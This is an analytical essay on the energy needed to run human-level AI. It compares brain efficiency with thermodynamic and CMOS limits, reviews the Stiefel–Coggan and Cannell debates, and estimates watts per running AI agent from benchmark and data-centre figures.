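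Neither can prove his case without the algorithm in question. Byrnes's own main doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with scale. An AI built that way could replace workers well before anyone worked out how to run it on a gaming PC, so his estimate is better evidence of how far *w* might eventually fall than of its value today.

### The argument that superintelligence needs too much energy

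Some scientists have used such calculations to argue that human-level AI would need too much energy to be feasible for a long time. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer as capable as a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, over half the power humanity used, and that computers would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. In *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), Anders Sandberg calculated that Krauss must have assumed at least 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. He pointed out that people can get any answer they like from this method by choosing the number of operations they multiply by the energy per operation.

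Stiefel and Coggan made the most developed argument of this kind in 2023. They call their formula the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E(ASI) = E(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

| Term | Meaning | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| E(brain) | Power of one brain | 12 W | An estimate lower than the usual 20 W |
| *f* | How many times less efficient computers are | 2.7 × 10^13 | A simulation of mouse brain tissue |
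| *G* | Number of brains to outdo | 8 × 10^9 | The world's population |
| *s* | Margin of superiority | 3 | Human brains are three times the size of chimpanzees' |

The product is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. If the AI has to outdo only one person, *G* is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10^14 watts, still about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. In a preprint, Stiefel and Coggan called this a "hard limit" on superintelligence. In the published paper, they more cautiously describe superintelligence as highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on present kinds of computer, but possible in principle, perhaps with machines built from organic molecules.

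Stiefel and Coggan took *f* from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it at the same power per neuron would take 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, taking more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity, so they multiplied by 30,000 as well.

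Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 225 million, but the paper has 900 million. Correcting this error makes *f* about 7 × 10^12, a quarter of the published value. The error hardly matters, because the result is at least hundreds of times America's power supply.

### Simulating a brain or doing its work

*f* is large mainly because the simulation uses so much computation. At the Blue Brain Project's rate, simulating one second of a whole human brain would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The project's computer also used about 185 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP, whereas an H100 at full speed uses about 0.7, though for less precise arithmetic. With Carlsmith's central estimate and an H100, *f* would be about 58.

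Stiefel and Coggan consider their *f* a lower bound, because the simulation still leaves out many processes inside cells. But adding those processes would increase the computation the simulation needs without changing anything the brain does. Carlsmith cites estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of a brain to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of the same brain that follows individual molecules. If Stiefel and Coggan had chosen another level of detail, their equation could have given almost any amount of energy, so *f* measures what it takes to simulate a brain at one level of detail rather than what it takes to do the brain's work.

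Computers already use much less energy than the brain for some tasks. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A 100-watt processor would use a tenth of a joule even if it took a millisecond.

The AI systems of 2026 provide a broader test of whether *f* could be as high as 2.7 × 10^13. At that value, matching one brain would take 324,000 gigawatts, and the New Carlisle data centre, with about one gigawatt, could match only some 320,000 neurons, fewer than a honeybee has. Yet AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and a data centre of this size can run a great many of them at once.

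Stiefel and Coggan anticipated some of this. They suggest that leaving out the biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but that this would still not solve the problem. (It would bring the single-brain case down to about 970 gigawatts, slightly less than the generating capacity of the United States.) They also deny that success at a particular task, such as writing text, shows human-like intelligence, because they think clever programs that take shortcuts are not robust or adaptable enough to count as intelligent.

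Stiefel and Coggan assume, without showing it, that intelligence requires as much computation as the brain performs. They may be right that some human abilities need much more computation than writing text does, and nobody knows how much the abilities that today's AI systems lack will take. But a system that did all of an accountant's work with a millionth of the brain's computation would still replace the accountant, even if they denied that it was intelligent. They also use the argument to conclude that an AI takeover is very unlikely, but a takeover would depend on what AI systems can do rather than how much computation they use.

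They compare the situation to a car and an ox, which have to do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. The comparison supports measuring the task, because an engineer who wants to know how much fuel the car needs would weigh the cart and measure the road, and would have no reason to simulate the ox's muscles.

The equation is still useful with a different *f*. With an *f* of 58, an AI that outdid one person by a factor of three would need about 2 kilowatts. One that outdid a million people by the same factor would need 2 gigawatts, about twice the capacity of New Carlisle. Outdoing all eight billion would take about 17,000 gigawatts, nearly as much as the 19,000 that humanity now gets from fuel and electricity generation. If AI were no more efficient than this, energy could therefore limit a system that had to out-think everyone on Earth combined, but it would not prevent one that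 did the work of a few million people.

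## How close brains and chips are to the physical limits of computing

Hardware that did the same computation with less energy would lower *w*, the power needed to run each digital worker. Thermodynamics limits how far any hardware can reduce this energy. Today's chip technology has much tighter limits, which a new technology could remove. People who argue about whether the brain is "near the limit" often mean different limits.

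### The least energy for erasing a bit

A bit is anything that can be in either of two states, such as a particle in the left or right half of a box. A machine erases the bit by putting the particle in the left half, whichever half it started in.

Entropy is a measure of how many arrangements a system could be in. For *W* equally likely arrangements it is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln is the natural logarithm. Before the erasure the particle could be in two places, so *W* is 2. Afterwards *W* is 1, and the entropy has fallen by *k* ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain entropy *Q* / *T* when they absorb an amount of heat *Q*. Therefore

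*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

This is the Landauer limit. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules.

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed the limit in 1961, and it took about 50 years for anyone to measure so little heat. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes how physicists did so by using a laser to trap a tiny bead in a pair of wells and tracking it as it moved between them. The philosopher John Norton argues in *Hot Mess* that Landauer made his idea plausible without demonstrating it, but most physicists who study computation use it as a working rule.

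At 3.0 × 10^-21 joules per erasure, the brain's 20 watts would power about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Carlsmith's upper bound of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s comes from the same calculation, with one erasure per FLOP.

This number can't show how efficient the brain is, because nobody knows how many bits a brain has to erase to do its work. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that the brain does 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second and that each one erases 128 bits, which would take at least 2.37 watts. It estimates that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, only 1.26 times that minimum. With Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 operations per second, the same calculation would instead put the brain at about 8,000 times the minimum.

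The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that using Landauer's principle to bound the brain's computation is a bit like using the world's population to bound the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel says the brain is very unlikely to compute anywhere near the Landauer limit. Riedel mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

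### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the practical limit

Jacob Cannell argued in a 2022 essay that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that any conventional computer of its size could do. He therefore expected a slower AI takeoff. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that the brain is about a million times away from the limit. In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking Cannell's technical claims, and critics went through the argument step by step.

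**Reliable bits.** Cannell starts with the energy needed to keep a bit from changing by accident. Heat makes particles jostle, and the chance that this flips a bit depends on the height *E* of the energy barrier between its two states:

chance of an error ≈ e^(−*E*/*kT*)

Physicists measure such small energies in electronvolts (eV), each 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. A bit flips 1 or 2% of the time with a barrier of 0.1 eV, and almost never with a barrier of 1 eV. Ordinary circuits turn all of a bit's energy into heat when they overwrite the bit, so Cannell estimates that each reliable bit takes about 1 eV, more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

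The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputed this in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, arguing that a machine could in principle recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place, so only *kT* ln 2, or 0.69 *kT*, has to become heat. In a later post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, DaemonicSigil simulated a particle with four possible states in a row. The outer two represent 0 and 1, and the inner two start at high energy, forming a barrier between them. To erase the bit, the procedure slowly moves the particle into the inner states, where nothing separates 0 from 1, and then squeezes it into one of them. This took 0.81 *kT* on average, with an error rate of 10^-15. A simpler procedure from Landauer's own paper, which pushes the particle over the barrier, took about 20 *kT*.

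Cannell objected that whatever raises and lowers the barriers is also a physical device that has to be reliable. Both sides had cited the engineer Michael Frank, who eventually joined the discussion. He wrote that his figures were for conventional circuits, which discard the signal energy. Better procedures can in theory get closer to *kT* ln 2, but they take longer, and most analyses of them leave out the energy for the controls. So physics does not require Cannell's factor of 50, but nobody in the discussion could name a practical machine that avoids it.

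**Wires.** Cannell's next step is about moving information. He treats a wire as a row of tiles one nanometre long, each of which has to pass the bit to the next and uses up to 1 eV to do it. This comes to about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimetre, or 10 if the wire runs at low voltage and the machine corrects the resulting errors. Wires in real chips use between 10 and 100, which Cannell saw as confirmation. The brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, and he assumes that each stretch carries 10 bits per second:

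10^18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt

This is not far from Levy and Calvert's estimate that the cortex uses 3.5 watts of ATP on communication.

Critics disputed the tile model because moving a bit, unlike erasing one, has no minimum energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. A physicist who uses the name spxtr pointed out that signals do not hop along a wire from electron to electron, so the one-nanometre tile length is arbitrary. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces his calculation for a real coaxial cable. A one-watt signal sent through 100 metres of this cable loses 0.906 watts as heat. Given the noise in the cable, the remaining 0.094 watts is enough to carry about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.05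 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than the lower of Cannell's two figures.

Cannell replied that he had meant wires thin enough to fit on a chip, and that equipment using coaxial cable actually loses 1 to 5 femtojoules. (Spxtr answered that such figures include the electronics at each end.)

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes argues that the tile model gives nearly the right number for the energy lost in chip wires only by coincidence. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal well above the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler. The energy lost in charging a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose roughly half a million times more energy than they have to. Byrnes put 500 millivolts into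 the ordinary formula for charging a wire and got a result close to Cannell's.

Engineers could reduce this loss with switches that work at very low voltages, or with tiny converters that raise the voltage just before each transistor. Byrnes lists several candidates, including mechanical switches that close when their parts touch. Some have worked in laboratories, but a chip would need billions of them, and he isn't particularly optimistic. He thinks Cannell was wrong about the physics, but that large reductions in wire losses will be very hard to achieve.

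**Synapses.** The last step is the synapse's response to an incoming signal, which Cannell compares to multiplying the signal by the strength of the connection. The synapse does this in analogue form, with the number of charged particles that cross the membrane representing the result. Because that number fluctuates at random, precision requires many particles. In his model, *b* bits of precision take about 2^(2*b*) particles. Eight bits take about 65,000, which he rounds to 100,000. At 0.1 eV each, these particles use about 10^-15 joules. With 10^14 to 10^15 such events per second, the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

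Adding the watt for wiring gives a minimum of between one and two watts. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at about 10.

DaemonicSigil answered that computers don't have to multiply in analogue form, and that a digital machine at the Landauer limit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV in Cannell's estimate. Cannell called the 0.32 eV figure nonsense, because a real digital multiplier has around 10,000 transistors with wires between them, and each of its bits has to be reliable.

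Cannell's result also depends heavily on the eight bits of precision. He cites measurements that put the average precision at about five bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. His formula gives about 1,000 particles for five bits, a 64th of the number for eight. He argues that some synapses are more precise than average and use most of the energy, and that learning needs more precision than passing on a signal does.

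### Whether pumping so many ions is wasteful

Yudkowsky thought Cannell's conclusion failed a basic sanity check. Passing on one signal takes thousands of neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, which the cells then have to pump back, and each step turns energy into heat. He thought such a process could not possibly be within even a factor of 1,000 of the thermodynamic limit.

Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget for rodents works out at 165,000 ATP molecules for each release of glutamate. An ATP molecule provides 20 to 30 times the Landauer limit, so one release uses about four million times the limit, or roughly 10^-14 joules.

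A release would waste almost all of this energy if it only passed on a single yes or no, as Yudkowsky says, but it uses only about ten times Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit multiplication. Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree about how much work a synapse does, so they could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the brain's efficiency. Cannell agreed that a synapse would be extremely wasteful if it did the work of a single logic gate, but replied that it stores the strength of its connection, multiplies, amplifies the signal and adjusts itself as the brain learns.

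Efficient synapses alone would not make the brain efficient at its job. A reader pointed out in a comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that FLOP/s measure results that a computer delivers to its user, whereas synaptic operations are events inside the brain. In Sandberg's example, a person sorting a list would waste most of the energy even if every synapse worked at the physical limit, because a computer can sort it in far fewer operations.

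### How the contest ended

The contest drew more than 100 technical comments. Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman on the subject, rewarded new and substantial technical arguments and did not rule on who was right. He awarded $150 each to DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Byrnes and Ege Erdil. Erdil had pressed both sides to say exactly where they disagreed and was the first to suggest testing the wire claim on a real cable. Cannell paid part of the prize money.

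The awards are therefore weak evidence about the physics. Gietelink Oldenziel's change of mind is slightly better evidence, since he had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view. He became "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

Cannell agreed that he should write "limits for conventional computation" when he meant computers that discard the energy of their bits, and he regretted calling his wire estimate "fundamental". He still thinks the estimate reflects a real trade-off between size and energy, because evolution and chip designers used different materials and arrived at similar energies for thin wires. That may be true, but the trade-off limits an AI company much less than it limited evolution, because a data centre can be much larger than a brain.

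### How far chips are from their own limits

The table sets the energies from this debate beside that of an H100 chip.

| Event | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature | 3 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| Discarding one reliable bit (1 eV) | 1.6 × 10^-19 | about 50 |
| 8-bit analogue multiplication, Cannell's minimum | 10^-15 | about 300,000 |
| One glutamate release in a rodent | 10^-14 | about 4 million |
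| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | 7 × 10^-13 | about 240 million |

A chip switches thousands of transistors to multiply two 16-bit numbers, so even a perfect conventional chip would use far more than the energy of one erasure. The factor of 240 million in the last row therefore overstates how much more efficient conventional chips could become. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) warns for the same reason that FLOPs per joule and erasures per joule are not strictly comparable. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that present chips use 1,000 to a million times the Landauer limit each time a logic gate switches.

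*Photons = Tokens* also calculates, starting from 1.8 joules per token, that AI hardware is 10^19 to 10^20 times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Dividing 1.8 joules by the energy needed to erase about 17 bits, enough to specify one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, gives a ratio of this size. That energy would cover recording the token but not computing which token to record, so the ratio is a poor guide to how efficient a chip could be. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) more cautiously treats limits of this kind as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware.

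The limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips, is more useful for planning. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates it in two ways, one based on the energy lost in wires and the other on the total of the main energy uses in a chip designed purely for efficiency. Combining the two gives a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips.

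*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this estimate as its ceiling for chips, with an uncertainty of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, in either direction. The possible gain over 2023 chips would then probably be 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Newer chips have already achieved part of that gain. *GATE* also notes that other bottlenecks could stop progress before chips reach this limit.

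Cannell's estimate of how far ordinary silicon can improve was close to Erdil's. In 2022 he thought graphics chips were a factor of 10 to 100 from their practical limits, and he expected less than a tenfold improvement in practice. His critics mostly objected to the claim that physics forbids anything better.

### Hardware that works differently

A chip that simulated a brain would use much of its energy fetching connection strengths from memory. Cannell calculated that moving 10^15 bits over three centimetres of wire takes about 3,000 joules. A graphics chip that did this 100 times a second, once for each step of the simulation, would need 300 kilowatts for a single brain. Running many copies together would spread this energy among them, as with agents in a batch. The brain avoids this because each synapse stores its strength and calculates in the same place.

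Neuromorphic chips copy this arrangement to some degree. IBM's NorthPole, presented in 2023, keeps all its memory next to its processing units. On an image-recognition test, it did about 25 times as much work per joule as a graphics chip made with similar technology. But it has only 224 megabytes of memory, so the 40-gigabyte model that fits on one H100 would need about 180 NorthPole chips.

Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, is closer to a brain in design because its artificial neurons send each other spikes. It has 1.15 billion neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. At the same power per neuron, a system with the brain's 100 billion neurons would draw about 226 kilowatts. Intel reports that the machine can run 20 times faster than a brain. Adjusting for that speed lowers the figure to about 11 kilowatts, which is still more than 500 times what a brain uses. Hala Point's neurons are also much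 simpler than real ones.

Optical hardware uses light instead of electric current. Light loses very little energy as it travels, which makes it useful for links between chips. It is less promising inside a chip, because its wavelength is about a thousand times larger than the smallest electronic parts and because converting signals into light and back takes energy. Cannell estimated in 2022 that the optical links of the time saved energy only over distances above about five centimetres. Byrnes knows of no plan to replace most of the wiring inside chips with light.

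Light can also do the arithmetic. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported a photonic processor that ran standard neural networks at 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100 at full speed. The result showed that optical processors can run real AI models accurately, but it did not show that they save energy.

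Reversible computing could in principle use less energy per operation than the Landauer limit, because the limit applies only to erasing information. A logic gate that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1 erases information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough extra output to reconstruct its inputs. After the calculation, the machine copies the answer and runs everything backwards, which clears the extra bits without erasing them. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces this research to work by Charles Bennett in 1973 and describes decades of later papers on the extra time and memory that reversible programs need.

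Experts disagree about whether reversible computing will ever be practical. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert reports that statistical physicists now regard logically reversible computation as a non-starter. Frank, who has spent much of his career on it, considers it more promising than finding better ways to erase bits, but he accepts that it has its own overheads and needs much more work before it is practical. The start-up Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered some of the energy from its own circuits, but those circuits were small, and the chip is a long way from one that can run a language model.

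### How much room is left

Ordinary silicon alone could probably become efficient enough to match the brain's power use. If the two-hundredfold gain from Ho and colleagues applied to 16-bit arithmetic, the 700 watts an H100 would need on Carlsmith's central estimate would fall to 3.5 watts, about a sixth of the brain's power use. A gain of 40 would reduce it to 17.5 watts, and a gain of 1,000 would reduce it to 0.7 watts.

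These figures cover only the chip and assume that memory can supply data fast enough. They also depend on how much computation it takes to match a brain. If it took 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range that Carlsmith trusts most, the machine would still use 350 watts after the two-hundredfold gain. Getting down to 20 watts would then require either a technology beyond CMOS or an algorithm that needs less computation than the brain's, both of which thermodynamics allows.

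## How much power a running AI agent draws

An AI agent's power use depends as much on how a company runs the model as on the chips it buys. The same server can use more than 30 times as much energy per token to serve one user as to serve many at once.

### Where the energy goes when a model writes

A language model answers a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt, processing many tokens in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which takes little arithmetic but requires reading a lot of data from memory, namely the model's weights and the stored context of each request. When a model is split across several chips, they must also send each other intermediate results for every token.

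Many recent models save energy by using only some of their weights for each token. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which has about 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion per token. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two smaller models. The one that used all of its 32 billion weights needed 3.6 times as much energy per token as the one that used about 3 billion of its 30 billion. The energy saving was smaller than the roughly tenfold reduction in weights used, partly because the chips still have to hold all the weights in memory.

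Sharing the chips among many requests saves much more energy. Luo, Li and colleagues (*Where Does the Energy Go?*, 2026) measured the power draw of a whole server running a model with 27 billion weights. The server used about 30 joules per token when it solved one maths problem at a time, but 0.92 joules per token when it handled a steady stream of chat requests, many of them at once. It drew about 1,400 watts in both cases, but produced 48 tokens per second on the maths problems and nearly 1,500 on the chat requests.

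A coding agent that had the server to itself used even more energy, at 58 joules per token. Its context grew with every step, so each step took longer. The AI chips also sat idle while the agent's tools ran. Their power then fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the server's ordinary processors kept working.

Memory limits how many requests can share a chip. Chung and colleagues ran a model with 32 billion weights on a B200, an NVIDIA chip newer than the H100. When the chip processed 512 ordinary chats at once, it used 0.15 joules per token. Reasoning tasks produced answers 11 times as long, so only 128 requests fitted in memory, and the chip used 0.31 joules per token. A reasoning answer therefore used 23 times as much energy as a chat answer from the same model.

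Agents need even more memory for context. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the median agent request has 68,000 tokens of context and produces 247 tokens of output. The system has usually stored about 93% of that context from earlier steps, so it processes only 5,000 new tokens. This avoids much repeated computation, but the stored context takes up memory for as long as the agent is working.

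### Counting agents per megawatt

The most direct measurement of power per agent comes from AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026 and describes in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The company recorded AI agents fixing problems in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 steps. It replays these sessions on the hardware under test, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model, and adds agents until the system becomes too slow. The system passes if at least three quarters of the requests reach a target writing speed and 95% start producing text within a set time. Agents per megawatt is the largest number of agents at which the system passes, divided by the power of the chips.

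NVIDIA published the results for two of its systems. The GB300 is a recent chip that NVIDIA sells in racks of 72, and the H200 is an older chip closely related to the H100. The last column is one megawatt divided by the number of agents.

| Chip | Agents per chip | Agents per megawatt | Watts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 57.5 | 61,400 | 16 |
| H200 | 1.4 | 2,600 | 385 |

By these figures, each GB300 chip drew about 940 watts and each H200 about 540. The newer GB300 used less than twice as much power but served 41 times as many agents.

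The 16 watts per agent most likely apply to a speed of 30 tokens per second, and an agent running at 20 would take about 11 watts. The speed is uncertain because the two companies list different targets. Artificial Analysis gives 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second, and NVIDIA's general announcement also compares the systems at 20 and 60. But NVIDIA's technical post, which contains the figures in the table, lists 30, 100 and 300, with a note that the figures are for 30. Callahan (2026), in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 at 20 tokens per second. Multiplying agents by speed gives about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt for both Callahan's figure at 20 and NVIDIA's at 30, which is consistent with the same system running at two speeds. However, Callahan's figure is second-hand, and better software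 could also explain the difference between the two agent counts.

Later results don't directly update these numbers. By November 2026 the benchmark had moved to newer models, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives total tokens per second per megawatt as the main result. That total includes tokens the system reads from stored context, so it can't easily be converted into a number of agents.

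### Adding the rest of the data centre

The benchmark's figure of 16 watts per agent covers only the AI chips and their attached memory. A GB300 rack also contains ordinary processors, network switches and power supplies, and draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1,950 watts per AI chip. Epoch AI's factor of 1.2 for cooling and other building loads raises this to about 2,300 watts per chip. Each chip runs 57.5 agents, so each agent draws **about 40 watts**, 2.5 times the benchmark's figure. With the same overhead, an agent on the H200 would draw about 960 watts.

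Measurements of energy in use suggest a lower overhead. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, cites Google's finding that AI chips account for 58% of the energy behind a typical prompt when cooling and idle machines are counted. At that share, the GB300 agent would draw 28 watts. In the server that Luo and colleagues metered, the AI chips used 55 to 59% of the energy, not counting cooling for the building. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns against mixing measured energy use with power capacity, because a site has to reserve more power than its chips draw on average. Data centre sizes are usually given as capacity, so 40 watts is the better figure for working out how many agents a site could run.

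The benchmark also leaves out the power used by the agents' tools, because it replaces each tool call with a pause, typically of about a second, instead of running a program. Luo and colleagues' server had 96 processor cores, rated at 660 watts in total. If every agent kept one core constantly busy, tools would add about 7 watts per agent. An agent that compiles large programs could use many cores at once.

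Real agents may also have longer contexts than AgentPerf's requests, which average about 27,000 tokens of input. Quilici and colleagues at the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis built a similar benchmark, AgentX, from their own recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In their DeepSeek runs, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input. If the number of agents per chip fell in proportion to the increase in input, each agent would draw about three times as much power.

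The best closed models are probably also larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Quilici and colleagues think that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 are about the size of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights. If power rose in proportion to the number of weights, this would multiply it by another 1.75. Together with the longer contexts and the tools, that would bring the 40 watts to a little over 200. This is a rough guess, because power need not rise in proportion to either factor, but it is more realistic for a leading model than 16 watts.

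An agent's speed can affect its power draw more than any of the factors above. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200, and the number of users per chip from 236 to less than one. If the chip's power stayed the same, an agent running about ten times as fast would draw about 300 times as much power. It would finish each task in about a tenth of the time, so it would use about 30 times as much energy per task. A company short of power therefore has a strong reason to run many slow agents instead of a few fast ones.

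Even the slow ones are fast by human standards. Thirty tokens per second is about 22 words per second.

### How much newer chips save

NVIDIA's figures suggest that moving to the next generation of chips cut the power per agent by a factor of 24. Chung and colleagues compared the H100 and the B200, from the same two generations, and found a much smaller improvement. At equal speed, the B200 used a median of 35% less energy per token, with results ranging from 82% less to 53% more.

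Memory explains much of the difference. An H200 server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 gigabytes in all. Even at half a byte per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up 800 gigabytes, which leaves little room for contexts. A GB300 rack has more than 20,000 gigabytes. Most models that Chung and colleagues tested were much smaller, so the older chips could also serve them in large batches.

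Results from AgentX fit this explanation. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 delivered up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about 80 times as many on the larger Kimi K3. But a company that owned only H200s would probably choose a smaller model or spread a large one over many servers, so the 80-fold gain is a poor guide to how much power it would save by upgrading.

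The AgentPerf comparison also favours the newer chip because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 entry itself. No manufacturer had submitted an entry for the H200, so staff at Artificial Analysis set it up, and they warn that it may have more room for improvement. Its 385 watts per agent is therefore probably more than a well-tuned H200 system would draw.

The next generation, Vera Rubin, is already in production. *NVIDIA's Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that it produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300. NVIDIA made this measurement itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. NVIDIA also compared the two at 160 tokens per second per user, which is close to the GB300's maximum speed. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*, GB300 systems handle about 530 sessions at 70 tokens per second, 172 at 111, and only one at 151.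 The systems differ in size, but not by nearly enough to explain this drop. Dividing the 16 watts by 30 would therefore overstate the gain, because those agents run at a speed that suits the GB300 well.

Better chips are only one source of savings. Bahi cites Google's claim that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. That reduction is far larger than the one Chung and colleagues measured for a new chip, so much of it probably came from changes to the models and how Google serves them.

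### From running agents to finished tasks

An agent that runs all day may finish a week's work or produce nothing usable. Calculating *w*, the power required per digital worker, from an agent's power draw therefore requires knowing how much energy a finished piece of work takes.

Short chat answers are the best-studied case. Bahi found that five estimates of the energy used by an ordinary answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar system agree to within a factor of 1.8. Harder requests use much more energy. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites a modelled estimate of 33.8 watt-hours for a long GPT-5 prompt with a high level of reasoning, about 100 times as much as a short answer. The table adds Bahi's figures for agents and Luo and colleagues' measurements of coding tasks.

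| Piece of work | Watt-hours (range) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Measured by Google |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | Seven estimates |
| Answer with reasoning | 4.7 (1.1–34) | Mostly one modelling study |
| Long GPT-5 prompt, high reasoning | 33.8 | Modelled |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 (60–290) | One user's logs |
| Coding task, agent alone on a server | 830 | Measured |
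| One developer's agents for a day | 2,150 (1,200–5,900) | Two users' logs |

The last row comes closest to a digital worker. Averaged over 24 hours, 2,150 watt-hours is 90 watts, slightly less than a human body uses. If the agents did as much as the developer would have done alone, *w* would be 90 watts. But a developer with agents may do several people's work, or spend much of the day correcting the agents' work.

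The figures for agents are also the least certain in Bahi's database. They come from the logs of two people, Simon Couch and Zeke Hausfather, who multiplied their token counts by estimates of the energy per token. Couch's estimates are 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens of output, 390 per million tokens of new input, and 39 per million tokens of stored context. Applied to the median Copilot request, they give

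247 output tokens: 0.5 watt-hours

5,000 new input tokens: 2.0 watt-hours

63,000 stored tokens: 2.5 watt-hours

or about 5 watt-hours in total. Half of this is for stored context, the part that nobody outside the AI companies can check. Hausfather allows it to take anywhere from 1% to 25% as much energy as new input, which would put the total between about 3 and 9 watt-hours.

AgentPerf suggests that Couch's estimates are too high for the newest hardware. At the benchmark's limits, the Copilot request would take about 18 seconds, ten to produce the first token and eight to write the rest. If it used 5 watt-hours in that time, it would draw about 1,000 watts. That is close to the 960 watts for an agent on the H200, but five times the 200 or so for a large model with long contexts on the GB300. A task estimated at 150 watt-hours by Couch's method might therefore use about 30 on a well-run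 GB300 system.

The 830 watt-hours that Luo and colleagues measured are too high for a different reason. Their agent had the whole server to itself for about 35 minutes per task, during which it wrote about 51,000 tokens. The same server used 0.92 joules per token when it served many chat users, and at that rate the agent's tokens would have taken only 13 watt-hours. A busy coding service would use an amount between these two, because long contexts and tool calls prevent its users from sharing a server as efficiently as chat users do.

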